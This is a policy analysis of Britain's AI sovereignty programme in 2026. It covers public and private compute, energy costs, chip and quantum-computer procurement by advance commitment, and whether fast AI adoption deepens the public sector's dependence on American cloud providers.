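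So Britain can easily afford the compute to keep essential services going in an emergency, though probably not the compute for a frontier laboratory. This is one answer to Reeves's open question of how much is enough. Isambard-AI is not ready for this role, since researchers share it and a hospital would need guaranteed capacity at more than one site. But the roadmap says the government will use the AI Research Resource to respond to public health threats and security emergencies, and the government could start by rehearsing for one.

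### The AI Growth Zones

Most of the compute in Britain will be private. The UK government forecast in July 2025 that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, three times the capacity of all its data centres at the time. Most of these were for general business computing and could not supply enough power for AI chips.

The government is creating AI Growth Zones, where data-centre developers get help with planning permission and electricity connections. By January 2026 it had designated five, in Oxfordshire, the North East, Lanarkshire, North Wales and South Wales. It credited them with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs. Each should supply at least 500 megawatts (MW) by 2030, and one should pass 1 GW.

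A designation is not a data centre, and the UK government described moving from one to the other as work still to be done. The government lists the zones without saying who will own the machines in each, but some of the main developers are known:

- **North East:** the American investment firm Blackstone is behind the site at Blyth, and Nscale chose Cobalt Park, near Newcastle.
- **South Wales:** the lead developer is Vantage, an American data-centre company.
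- **Lanarkshire:** DataVita, a Scottish company, is working with CoreWeave, an American cloud company.
- **Oxfordshire:** the zone is centred on Culham, the home of the state's Atomic Energy Authority.
- **North Wales:** the government has promoted the area for its planned small nuclear reactors.

According to the roadmap, the zones will end Britain's reliance on foreign providers and shield important parts of its economy from crises abroad. The second claim is partly true, because a data centre in Wales would keep working if a storm or a war cut the cables to Ireland. The first is hard to reconcile with the list of developers. If Vantage leases a data hall to an American cloud company that runs an American model on American chips, a hospital using that model relies on overseas providers at almost every layer.

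The state's own machines will provide only a small share of Britain's computing power. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. On that basis, 6 GW would power about 4.3 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are closely related to those in Isambard-AI. The public target of 420 exaFLOPS is equivalent to about 108,000 H100s, or 2.5 per cent of that number.

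Developers want the planning help and electricity discounts that the government has promised in Scotland and the North East, so ministers could ask private sites for more protection in return. They could require each large site to reserve a small share of its chips for essential services in an emergency, and to load those chips with a model that British officials have already tested. Reserving a few hundred chips would be a trivial burden for a 500 MW site. This would not settle who can give the operator orders, so some of the reserved capacity should be with companies that have no American parent.

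BT and Nscale are also building what they call sovereign AI data centres at three BT sites, and Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has committed about £1.7 billion to increase its British capacity to 65 MW by 2027, according to Hazell. These projects would at least give the hospital a choice of operators that aren't American.

### Where Kendall's 70 per cent comes from

Kendall told the Royal United Services Institute in April 2026 that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, "up from around 60% a year ago". She gave no source, but the figure probably came from Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published three weeks earlier, estimated that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent.

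If that was Kendall's source, she had the share right but overstated how fast it grew. Epoch AI put the five companies' share at 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. That is a rise of about eight percentage points in nearly two years, whereas Kendall implied ten in one year. Epoch AI's newsletter rounded the numbers differently, to about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. This may explain her starting point, but the newsletter covers the same period.

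These figures are Epoch AI's estimates, based on chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. They measure ownership, while Kendall spoke of control. OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A contract may give OpenAI the use of a Microsoft machine for years, which limits what Microsoft can do with it.

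The figures also don't show where the chips are. American companies often build data centres abroad, and a Google machine in Britain counts towards Google's share. Chatham House separately claimed that most compute is physically in the United States. Britain could lower that proportion a little by attracting American companies' data centres, but this would not reduce the five companies' 70 per cent share and might raise it.

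Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total and more than 900 times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. Even if Britain reached 6 GW tomorrow using H100s, it would have slightly less compute than Google had at the end of 2025. Kendall said in January that Britain should not try to "outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*.

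### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

OpenAI's plans for the North East show how uncertain the private part of the programme is. In September 2025 OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, a project to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. OpenAI said it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and possibly 31,000 later. Even the first stage would have had more chips than Isambard-AI.

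On 9 April 2026, three weeks after Reeves's lecture, OpenAI paused the project. It said it would go ahead once regulation and energy prices in Britain made such a long-term investment workable, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The complaint about regulation concerned copyright. Ministers had planned to let AI developers train on copyrighted work without permission, but backed away in March after protests from musicians and other artists. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave no date for resuming.

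Little work was under way when the project was paused. Cobalt Park, the only site the partners had named, already had about 35 MW of data-centre capacity. Computer Weekly found no planning application to add more and no building work. Ministers could not hold OpenAI to its plans because its agreement with them was non-binding.

Several people doubted the official reasons. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, thought OpenAI was cutting its risks before selling shares to the public, and perhaps pressing ministers for better terms. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulation argument "laughable" because the rest of Europe has similar copyright disputes, but he found energy costs more believable.

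Events in Norway support the sceptics. OpenAI had also been negotiating for capacity at an Nscale site in Narvik but did not reach a deal. Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 chips there instead, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Norway has some of Europe's cheapest electricity, so if OpenAI was pulling back there as well, British power prices can't be the whole explanation.

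The pause in Stargate UK set back growth in the North East much more than it set back sovereignty. The project would have been built in Britain by a British company, but with American chips and models. A hospital using it would have been less vulnerable to a cut cable, but the US could still have ordered the model withdrawn.

### What electricity costs a British data centre

OpenAI was still right that British electricity is expensive. Robinson and Asthana Gibson estimated the annual electricity cost of a 100 MW data centre at 2023 industrial prices.

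| Country | Annual electricity bill | Implied price per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £226.5 million | 25.9p |
| France | £156.3 million | 17.8p |
| Sweden | £67.0 million | 7.6p |
| United States | £56.8 million | 6.5p |

The last column is each bill divided by the 876 million kilowatt-hours that such a site would use if it ran at full power all year. Few sites do, so real bills would be lower in every country, but the ratios between countries would stay the same. Prices in 2023 were also unusually high after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a large customer in a Growth Zone might now pay much less.

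Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic helped fund the research programme behind these estimates, according to the Social Market Foundation's *High energy prices threaten UK AI world-leading status*. All three would benefit from cheaper power. The think tank says it kept full editorial control, and the underlying prices come from government statistics.

A data centre's electricity bill is about four times as high in Britain as in the United States, but the difference in total cost is much smaller because the chips cost so much more than the electricity. Nebius's plans imply a cost of at least £26 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 100 MW site would cost £2.6 billion, or £520 million a year spread over five years. Electricity brings the annual total to about £577 million in the United States and £747 million in Britain. On these rough figures, Britain is about 30 per cent more expensive, which is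 still enough to send a company elsewhere if it doesn't care where its machines are.

Companies can train a model almost anywhere, but services that respond to people in real time benefit from being near their users. One expert told Robinson and Asthana Gibson that British cloud companies were already raising money at home and building in Iceland, Denmark and Norway. Splitting the work this way may be reasonable for sovereignty. Britain could train its models in Norway, where a friendly government and cheap hydropower make the risk bearable, while the machines that hospitals use every day stay in Britain. It would have to bring back a copy of each finished model.

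Electricity supply may be a bigger obstacle than price. At two-thirds of full power, 6 GW of data centres would use about 35 terawatt-hours a year. Robinson and Asthana Gibson cite the same figure as the grid operator's upper forecast for all British data centres in 2050, two decades after the government's target date. In parts of west London, a shortage of grid capacity has already delayed new housing until 2035. Computer Weekly judged the 6 GW target out of reach unless operators speed up.

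### The letter asking for £20 billion

In an open letter to Burnham and Narayan on 28 September 2026, technology executives asked the new government for far more money, at least £20 billion over five years, for British AI compute, data centres, power and networks. The money would come through public investment, joint investment with companies, and guarantees to buy their services. The executives also wanted changes to planning and energy policy, a fast route to government contracts, and support for British models, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*.

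The signatories included PA Consulting, BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), Kainos and Sopra Steria. Koopman (2026) reported in *'Resilience or reliance'* that the British start-up Cosine coordinated the letter.

Most of them sell what they were asking the government to buy. BT is building data centres, HPE makes supercomputers such as Isambard-AI, and the consultancies install IT systems for ministries. Several are also foreign. HPE is American, and the parent companies of Telefónica Tech, Leonardo and Sopra Steria are Spanish, Italian and French. A "sovereign" programme on their terms would send some of its £20 billion abroad, though that may be unavoidable given who makes the equipment.

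Cosine is training a coding model called Lumen Sovereign on Isambard-AI with 500,000 free GPU hours from the state, according to *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026). Those hours provide about 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1 per cent of the frontier-sized run above. That is enough to adapt an existing open-weight model or train a smaller one, but a company that wants to do more needs far more compute. Cosine lists BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech among its partners for the model. It says the model will have "zero dependence on foreign infrastructure", although Nvidia designed the chips it is training on.

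The signatories have an interest in the outcome, but they could still be right. They asked for £20 billion, ten times what the government has set aside for public compute up to 2030. At Nebius's rate of £26 million per megawatt, that would buy less than 800 MW, or about 13 per cent of the 6 GW target. The large cloud companies committed more than $300 billion to compute in 2025. So £20 billion is too little for Britain to compete with them, but far more than a backup for essential services would need. It might suit a government that wanted to train its own large models, but neither Reeves nor Healey proposed that.

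The group asked the government to publish a Sovereign AI Capability Plan within 90 days, by 27 December. No public reply to the letter has come to light. Healey's AI package in October offered nothing on the scale the executives wanted. But their request that critical infrastructure not rely on a single AI model would cost very little, because ministers could make it a condition of the next hospital contract without building any data centres.

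## Chips and quantum computers: the state as first customer

Britain's public supercomputers run on American chips, partly because there is no British alternative. Investors hesitate to fund a new chip until someone has agreed to buy it, and few customers will order a chip that doesn't exist yet. Reeves and Kendall wanted the state to solve this problem by placing the first order, both for AI chips and for quantum computers.

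### How an advance market commitment works

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that nobody sells yet, if it meets a technical standard agreed beforehand. That is the definition in the UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Smyth and Heikkilä (2025), in *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, reported that ministers modelled their promise on the way Britain bought COVID-19 vaccines. In its simplest form it has four steps:

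1. The state names a sum of money and a standard. For AI chips, the hardware has to outperform the best available.
2. Companies develop the product with their own or their investors' money.
3. If the product falls short of the standard, the state pays nothing and the company bears the loss.
4. If the product meets the standard, the state has to buy it, even if ministers have lost interest.

A grant pays for the attempt, so the state loses its money if the attempt fails. Under an advance commitment, the state pays only if the product meets a set standard, and the main risk to the taxpayer is choosing the wrong one. If the state asks for a chip that beats the best of 2026 and the chip arrives in 2028, Nvidia may already sell something better.

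An example with invented numbers shows why the state's promise to be the first customer helps a company raise money. Suppose a chip costs £60 million to develop and would earn £200 million if it worked and found customers. Investors see a 40 per cent chance that it will work and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that customers will trust an unknown supplier. The expected return is 0.4 × 0.5 × £200 million, or £40 million, which is less than the cost, so they refuse to invest. A guaranteed first order would give the company a working installation to show other customers, which might raise the 50 per cent chance to 80 per cent. The expected return would then be £64 million, just enough to justify the investment. The order would not improve the 40 per cent chance that the chip works, because that depends on the design.

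### What a quantum computer is for

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of both, and *n* qubits together can be in a combination of 2<sup>n</sup> states. Reading the qubits gives only one of those states. A useful program therefore has to make the wrong answers cancel out and the right ones reinforce each other before anyone reads the result.

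On the day of Reeves's lecture, one UK government announcement said that a quantum computer can explore "dozens" of answers at once, and another said "thousands". Neither mentioned that the computer has to make the wrong answers cancel out. Scientists know how to do this for only some kinds of problem, so neither number is a useful measure of what the machine can do. The most promising use is simulating molecules and materials, which could help in the search for drugs and better batteries. A large enough machine could also break much of the encryption in use today, but it would not help a hospital summarise patients' notes.

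Qubits also make frequent errors. A fault-tolerant machine corrects them as it runs by spreading each piece of information over many qubits. *Oxford-affiliated companies selected to help build UK’s first fault-tolerant quantum computer* (Indaco, 2026) quotes Ian Walmsley, a founder of the quantum company ORCA Computing, as saying the government intends Britain to own such a machine by 2035. In March ministers had talked of deploying quantum computers at scale by the early 2030s.

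### How the state will choose its quantum computers

The March package included up to £1 billion to buy large quantum computers. The programme leading up to the purchase is called ProQure, and the UK government's *Contracts for Innovation* sets out the rules for its first phase.

| Stage | Timing | Money | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | October 2026 to September 2028 | Up to £14 million per company | Designs, test results and access to a working prototype |
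| Phase 2 | After phase 1 | Up to £75 million per company | A complete computer that can tackle practical problems |
| Purchase | After 2030 | Up to £1 billion in total | Large-scale machines |

This is a looser promise than an advance market commitment. The state buys no computers in Phase 1, and a company that does well in it has no guaranteed place in the final purchase. The state also carries much more of the technical risk, because it covers all of a company's eligible costs, paying every quarter for completed milestones. That is reasonable because nobody knows yet which kind of qubit will work best, and few investors would fund a machine that the state might buy in five years.

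Each company must let outside users run programs on its prototype by July 2028, so that independent experts can check its performance. The assessors will weigh scientific, technical, industrial and commercial results. They also want a range of technologies, so a strong company could lose out because its technology resembles another company's. These criteria give officials a lot of discretion. The £1 billion purchase will need a clearer test, such as a chemistry problem the machine must solve within a set time.

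The competition opened on 27 March, and the government planned to award contracts by 17 September but didn't announce the winners until 5 December. Eleven companies will share more than £140 million, about £13 million each, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Britain's quantum pioneers backed to kickstart new era of reindustrialisation* (2026). The final contracts were still pending, according to EconoTimes' *Britain Chooses Quantinuum for Experimental Trapped-Ion Quantum Platform* (2026). If the July 2028 deadline for prototypes stands, the companies will have at least two months less than planned to build them.

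The money for the first two phases probably comes from the £500 million that the March package set aside for quantum computing, separately from the £1 billion. If so, about £360 million remains for phase 2, enough for four contracts at the full £75 million each.

### Oxford Ionics and the question of who counts as British

The government calls the eleven winners "UK-based", a more careful term than "British", since the rules let a company from any country lead a project if it does most of the work in Britain. UKRI's *UK leads the world into the quantum age* describes the programme as open to companies "from across the globe". A winner must also be free to use its technology in Britain and have the resources to run and maintain a complete machine there. It keeps the intellectual property, but the state gets certain royalty-free rights to use what the contract produces.

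Several winners are British start-ups, including ORCA, Quantum Motion and OQC. Aegiq, in Sheffield, is building a computer that uses light. *Government backs 11 quantum firms with £140m investment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Diraq, an Australian company, plans a test machine for research into error correction. Quantinuum, another winner, is listed on Nasdaq in New York and was formed by a merger of a Cambridge company and part of the American group Honeywell (Quantinuum, 2026).

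Oxford Ionics is the hardest to classify. Chris Ballance, a physicist at Oxford University, co-founded it to build computers whose qubits are single charged atoms. It was one of seven winners of an earlier £30 million public competition for test machines, according to *Science Minister Andrew Griffith announces the results of the £30m quantum computing* from the NQCC, Britain's national laboratory for quantum computing. In 2025 the American company IonQ bought Oxford Ionics for about $1.1 billion, almost all in IonQ shares. Under ProQure, IonQ will build a 256-qubit computer in Oxford and run it at the NQCC in nearby Harwell.

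The British state has backed the same team twice, first as a British company and then as part of an American one. The engineers still work in Oxford, and Ballance is now IonQ's president of quantum computing. But the rise in the company's value benefits IonQ's shareholders, and the US government can give IonQ orders. If it told IonQ to stop serving foreign customers, British researchers could lose access to a machine built nearby.

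Sebastian Weidt of Universal Quantum, a Sussex company, says that too much British quantum contract money goes abroad (Ingham, 2026, *Universal Quantum launches chip and calls for more UK quantum funding*). His company would benefit if ministers agreed. Excluding IonQ would have kept the money from an American parent, but it would also have denied Britain the use of an advanced machine and punished engineers in Oxford for a sale that ministers had allowed.

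The £1 billion purchase offers a better way to deal with foreign owners. Unlike a frontier model, a quantum computer is a physical object, so the state can own it outright. The state could also require a stock of spare parts, full technical documents and the right to have staff in Britain maintain the machine. IonQ could probably accept those terms, and they would be just as useful if another country bought one of the British start-ups.

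### What the quantum money does for AI today

Quantum funding makes up four-fifths of Reeves's March package but does almost nothing to reduce Britain's present dependence in AI. The planned AI supercomputer may include a quantum module, but it would be built mainly from other chips.

Spending the quantum money on AI computing instead would not have made much difference either. At the cost per megawatt implied by Nebius's plans, £1 billion buys about 38 megawatts of data-centre capacity, less than 1 per cent of what the government wants by 2030. The most useful precaution, a tested backup model on a few hundred reserved chips, costs so little that quantum spending can hardly have crowded it out.

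The better argument for the quantum funding is still that nobody dominates the market yet. The UK government says Britain has the second-largest number of quantum companies in the world. But the sale of Oxford Ionics shows that a foreign company can buy an early lead before much of a market exists.

### What is in the £1.1 billion hardware plan

Kendall launched the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) on 8 June. Its headline figure is £1.1 billion, but some of the sums in the plan are included in others.

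| Part of the plan | Amount | New or overlapping? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation, such as help with designing and testing chips | £120 million | New |
| Skills | £80 million | £45 million is new |
| Mixed-chip supercomputer | £750 million | Probably from the existing budget for public compute |
| Inference chips promised in advance | £150 million | Inside the £750 million; £100 million announced in November 2025 |
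| Later purchase of specialised chips | £250 million | Inside the £750 million |
| British Business Bank's stake in a Playground Global fund | Up to £150 million | New |

The innovation, skills, supercomputer and Playground sums add up to £1.1 billion, which already includes the £400 million for chips. A separate £18 million for hardware security takes the total slightly over £1.1 billion. The plan describes the money as "public and private investment", though these sums reach £1.1 billion without any private money.

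The UK government called the £750 million new, but the machine will join the AI Research Resource, which already had more than £1 billion to expand. If the £750 million comes out of that budget, only about £330 million of the package was new. That includes the £150 million for Playground, which was subject to checks and legal negotiations. A separate £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh is not part of the plan.

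Much of the mixed-chip machine may still be American. DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* describes a "spine" of general-purpose AI chips from an established supplier, surrounded by modules of specialised inference hardware. The established suppliers are mostly American, so a British chip would work alongside Nvidia's or AMD's. Once the state has spent £400 million on specialised chips, £350 million is left for the spine, storage, networking and everything else.

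On 8 December, ministers said they had "delivered" more than £300 million of the plan in six months (Cabinet Office, *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain*, 2026). The total included chip contracts they had announced two days earlier. They also welcomed up to £25 million in cloud credits from Amazon for British chip designers. The credits will help start-ups but also encourage them to design their chips on an American cloud.

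### Why inference chips may be an opening for newcomers

Inference means running a trained model, and an inference chip is specialised for it. When a hospital uses a model to summarise a patient's notes, the model generates the summary one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token.

If the model has 50 billion one-byte parameters and the chip can read 4 trillion bytes a second, fetching the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per parameter, or 100 billion in all, and a chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second finishes it in 0.1 milliseconds. With only one user, the chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time.

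Cloud companies reduce the waste by processing many users' requests together, so that each read from memory serves all of them. A newcomer can try to shorten the distance the data travels. Fractile, based in London and Bristol, does this by putting memory and arithmetic close together on the chip. OLIX makes different chips for different parts of the job. Lumai, an Oxford company, does some of the calculations with light, which could use less energy.

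Nvidia's software advantage also matters less for inference. Researchers developing a new model want the software tools they already know, which usually work best on Nvidia's chips. A customer who only wants to run a finished model needs much less software, so a start-up could focus on making its chip work with a few popular open-weight models.

Nvidia is pursuing the inference-chip market too. In December 2025 it reportedly agreed to pay about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, an American inference-chip company, and hired its founder. Google and Amazon design their own inference chips. British start-ups will therefore have to beat whatever these companies are selling when the start-ups' chips are ready.

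### The first contracts

Ministers meant to award the £150 million in the summer but announced the result on 6 December. Fractile, OLIX and Lumai won contracts worth £146.8 million between them, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). The department expects them to create 450 jobs. Their hardware will go into the AI Research Resource, where researchers can try it on real work.

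All three winners are British, although the rules did not guarantee that. The original announcement in November 2025 was about buying from British companies. By June the promise covered "innovative startups and British firms", and RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) said it was unclear whether these were the same companies. Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding* said the plan did not require the state to buy from companies based in Britain.

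The promise may have helped Fractile a little in raising private money, but it is unlikely to have been decisive. Fractile raised £165 million in May 2026 and more than £500 million in November, when the state also took a small stake. Both rounds came before the award, though investors knew that the government planned to buy chips like Fractile's. An equal share of the contracts would be about £49 million, which is small beside the £665 million or more that Fractile raised that year. Lumai could gain more if, as seems likely, it has less funding.

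The purchases were also meant to stop British chip companies from leaving for the United States, according to The Next Web's *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*. Fractile was reportedly in talks with Anthropic, according to the same article. A large order from a frontier laboratory could be worth far more than the government's and might give Fractile a reason to put its next office in California. The British contract can't do much to prevent that unless it specifies where Fractile must do its research.

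### British designs and foreign factories

If Anthropic bought Fractile's chips and came to rely on them, Britain would be something like the indispensable partner Kendall wanted it to be. It would still struggle to turn that position into leverage over the US government.

Fractile designs chips but has no factory. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures for companies such as Nvidia and Apple. The UK government admits in its hardware plan that leading-edge manufacture is "concentrated globally" and hard for small companies to use. Finished chips could go from Taiwan to an American data centre without passing through Britain. Ministers could try to block the export of new designs, but TSMC would already have the old ones. Such a ban would first hurt Anthropic, which might have been willing to keep serving British hospitals.

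The United States has much more leverage. Chip designers everywhere depend on American design software, and American export rules can cover chips made abroad with American technology. In 2020 the US used these rules to stop TSMC making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It could do the same to a British company, though only an extraordinary quarrel between the two allies would lead it to try.

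Britain can't solve this by building its own leading-edge chip factory. One costs $20 billion or more, at least 13 times the whole hardware plan. The government instead promises to find trusted manufacturing partners, at home and abroad, for British designers. That would help a start-up get its chips made, but in a shortage the start-up would still have to compete with Nvidia and Apple for factory capacity.

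Technologies that use light may be more promising. Oriole Networks, which spun out of University College London in 2023, makes equipment that moves data between AI chips as light. It is working with AMD and expects a wider launch in 2027. Photonic parts seldom need the most advanced factories, and Britain already manufactures some specialised photonic chips. If every large data centre needed Oriole's equipment, Britain would have more leverage than another good processor could give it. Oriole is a long way from that position, and its competitors include some of the world's largest chip companies.

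British chips are still worth having, if only because they would give the public supercomputers another supplier, with engineers in Bristol or Oxford who could fix faults and improve the software. If Nvidia put larger customers first, the state would have an alternative. However, a halt to production in Taiwan could stop deliveries from both suppliers.

### Is 5 per cent of $1 trillion realistic?

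Kendall told London Tech Week that the market for AI chips would reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that 5 per cent of it would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. But the hardware plan she had just published applies the $1 trillion to all semiconductors, including the ordinary chips in cars and washing machines. The business department did the same in December. The 5 per cent share is more doubtful than the market size, because demand for AI chips has grown so fast that Kendall's $1 trillion may turn out to be correct.

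The government gave no evidence for that share, and its own figures point to a smaller one. A study it published with the plan put the British chip industry's total revenue at £10.6 billion in 2024–25 and projected about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth was high. At $1.35 to the pound, $50 billion is £37 billion. British companies would therefore have to earn more than twice the high-growth figure from AI chips alone, only a few years after 2030.

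Kendall also promised tens of thousands of well-paid jobs, which fits her revenue figure. The industry employs 16,350 people, or one for every £650,000 of revenue. At that rate, £37 billion would support about 57,000 jobs. But a company that sells chips made in Taiwan pays part of its revenue to the factory there, so Britain would gain less than the full £37 billion.

Even a 5 per cent share wouldn't necessarily give Britain leverage, because customers who bought 5 per cent of their chips there could buy them elsewhere, perhaps at a higher price.

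### What became of Inmos

Kendall answered the doubters by citing Inmos, a state-backed chip company founded in 1978. Inmos struggled, but its former employees later helped to build Arm.

Inmos built its first factory in Colorado because it could find experienced chip engineers there, and built the one in Newport later. In 1984 Thorn EMI, a British electronics and music company, bought the state's 76 per cent stake for £95 million. Thorn EMI sold Inmos to SGS-Thomson in 1989, and the Inmos name disappeared in 1994.

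Its best-known product, the transputer, was a processor that could work in parallel with many other transputers. It was ahead of its time, since AI now depends on thousands of chips working together. But customers had to write their software in an unfamiliar way, and ordinary processors from companies such as Intel kept getting faster. The transputer's successor, the T9000, was late and slower than promised, and by then most customers had moved on.

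Fractile and OLIX face a similar danger from Nvidia. Inmos had public capital but no promise that the state would buy its chips. An advance commitment might have helped it win its first customers, though it would not have rescued the T9000. Ministers are holding back the £250 million for specialised chips until the most promising designs have matured. Some of that money could pay for a second generation of chips, the stage at which Inmos fell behind.

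## Fast adoption and public purchasing: does using more AI deepen dependence?

The state has ordered about £147 million of chips from British start-ups, but it spends billions a year on American cloud services, and Reeves wanted it to use far more AI. In June 2026 she repeated, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. She had also promised to avoid "excessive dependencies". These aims conflict whenever a hospital or company reorganises its work around a foreign system that it can't quickly replace.

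### Shandro's case for adoption

Alex Shandro, the lawyer who equates AI sovereignty with control, thinks fast adoption is Britain's sovereignty strategy, and a sensible one. His reasons, given in Solicitors Journal, are that British developers depend on foreign compute and that businesses can't expect an immediate return from a new technology. The gains come when it changes how people work, so businesses that start early should benefit early.

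This is a good argument for growth but a weaker one for sovereignty as Shandro defines it, because a company that adopts an American model gains no control over who can withdraw it. His point about time also explains how adoption can deepen dependence, since the changes a company makes to benefit from AI also make it hard to give up.

Suppose a hospital clinic lasts four hours and a doctor needs 20 minutes for each patient, so the clinic books 12. An AI tool that summarises notes saves four minutes a patient. If the hospital keeps booking 12, the doctor has a calmer day, and losing the tool does little harm. To get the full productivity gain, the hospital has to book 15 patients into the same four hours. If the tool then fails one morning, the doctor can see only 12 of them, and the other three go home without being seen.

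The hospital could avoid this risk by never booking the extra patients, or it could book them and keep a second tool ready, which costs more but preserves the gain.

### How fast British businesses are adopting AI

Shandro also said in March that the "AI hype machine" had "massively oversold" how fast AI was transforming industry. Later figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) show that AI use, at least, has spread quickly. *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in June 2026, up from about 12 per cent in 2023. Among businesses with more than 250 staff, the share was 49 per cent.

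But Shandro was talking about transformation, and the ONS was counting use, so a shop whose manager drafts emails with a free chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its fraud checks. Of the businesses using AI, 45 per cent relied on free software, 43 per cent bought external or ready-made products, and only 12 per cent developed their own. Government is at an early stage too. Reeves said in June that the Treasury was only starting to roll out AI agents, first for coding and analysis. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether Shandro was right. AI has also kept improving since he spoke, so a process that wasn't worth changing in March may be worth changing by December.

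Britain's current rank in the G7 is also unclear. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit*, Kendall (2026) said she had announced the goal in January and thought it well within reach, but neither she nor Reeves told the summit how they would measure it or where Britain ranked. National surveys are hard to compare because European ones usually cover businesses with ten or more staff and ask about a list of technologies, whereas the US Census Bureau's survey includes the smallest employers and asks about the previous two weeks. Such choices matter, since the British figure is 35 or 49 per cent depending on business size.

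Kendall argued that the countries that gained most from past technologies adopted them "the broadest and the deepest". A simple count of users measures only breadth. Britain could rank first in the G7 on that measure because millions of people used free American chatbots, but such use would do little for productivity or sovereignty.

### The June 2026 summit and the OECD estimate

Reeves justified fast adoption with an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. She said the OECD expected AI to add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth over the next decade, which could mean up to £140 billion of extra output by 2035.

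If those are yearly rates, the range of possible gains is much wider than she suggested. Growing 0.4 points faster for ten years would make an economy of roughly £3 trillion about 4 per cent larger, a gain of £120 billion. Growing 1.3 points faster would make it about 14 per cent larger, a gain of £410 billion. Her "up to" figure is close to the bottom of that range. She didn't explain it, but she may have assumed that the gains would build up slowly.

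Kendall presented an adoption package of more than £200 million at the summit. The package expands Bridge AI, which matches British companies with British AI, to £100 million. Each AI Growth Zone gets £5 million to help local businesses adopt AI and train their staff. Kendall also said that people had taken 1.7 million of the government's free AI courses by April. That figure is hard to compare with the target of training ten million people by 2030 because it counts courses rather than people.

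Bridge AI links adoption to British suppliers more directly than anything else in the package. The other measures could fully succeed even if every customer chose an American product.

### The Cambridge objection

The Cambridge researchers at ai@cam think roughly this is happening in the public sector. Public bodies adopt AI to become more efficient and buy it from established technology companies. British AI companies then lack anchor customers, large early buyers whose orders bring in revenue and prove that a product works. Public money therefore entrenches the dependence that the sovereignty programme is supposed to reduce.

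Their example of a company without enough customers is Tract, a British AI company that closed after two years. Its founders called the British market "too small, fragmented, and resistant to change". Tract's closure also supports Shandro's argument, since the company might have survived in a country that was quicker to adopt AI. ai@cam disagrees with current policy about who should get the orders, but it isn't asking for slower adoption. It argues that a country can't "bank" AI capabilities for later, because models go out of date and researchers lose touch with practical problems if nobody uses their work.

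MPs heard similar concerns that a few large companies dominate the AI market and that government purchasing doesn't get the best from all suppliers, according to The Stack's *UK gov's AI ambitions at odds with creaking legacy kit*. Smaller cloud companies told the competition regulator that public purchasing was a barrier to them, and some said the biggest providers had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants, according to Tech Policy Press's *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation*. These companies want the contracts themselves, but the spending figures suggest their complaints have some merit.

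Buying British would not be enough to protect a hospital from dependence. A small British supplier can go bankrupt or sell itself to a foreign buyer, and a hospital that has organised its clinics around that supplier's product would find it as hard to switch as if it had bought from a foreign company.

### Which companies supply the British state

In 2023–24, 95 per cent of central and local public bodies spent money on the hyperscalers' clouds, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s public sector runs on US cloud* (2026), which drew on a Computer Weekly analysis. Including software that runs on those clouds raises the share to 99 per cent. Of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to hyperscalers or their resellers. The Ministry of Defence was the biggest customer, at £1.09 billion, followed by the tax authority, HMRC, at £1.01 billion.

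The £9.9 billion can't all be a single year's spending on cloud computing. All British customers, including private companies, spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). Most of the £9.9 billion probably went on other things, such as Office software and equipment that resellers also supply. The state therefore spends less on cloud computing than the headline figure suggests, but almost every public body depends on it.

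Cloud contracts affect the choice of AI because the big cloud companies also sell access to models. If a council already keeps its documents with Microsoft and its staff work in Word, it can easily add Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A British rival would have to connect to the same documents, pass separate security checks and persuade the council to manage another contract.

### Why customers rarely leave a cloud company

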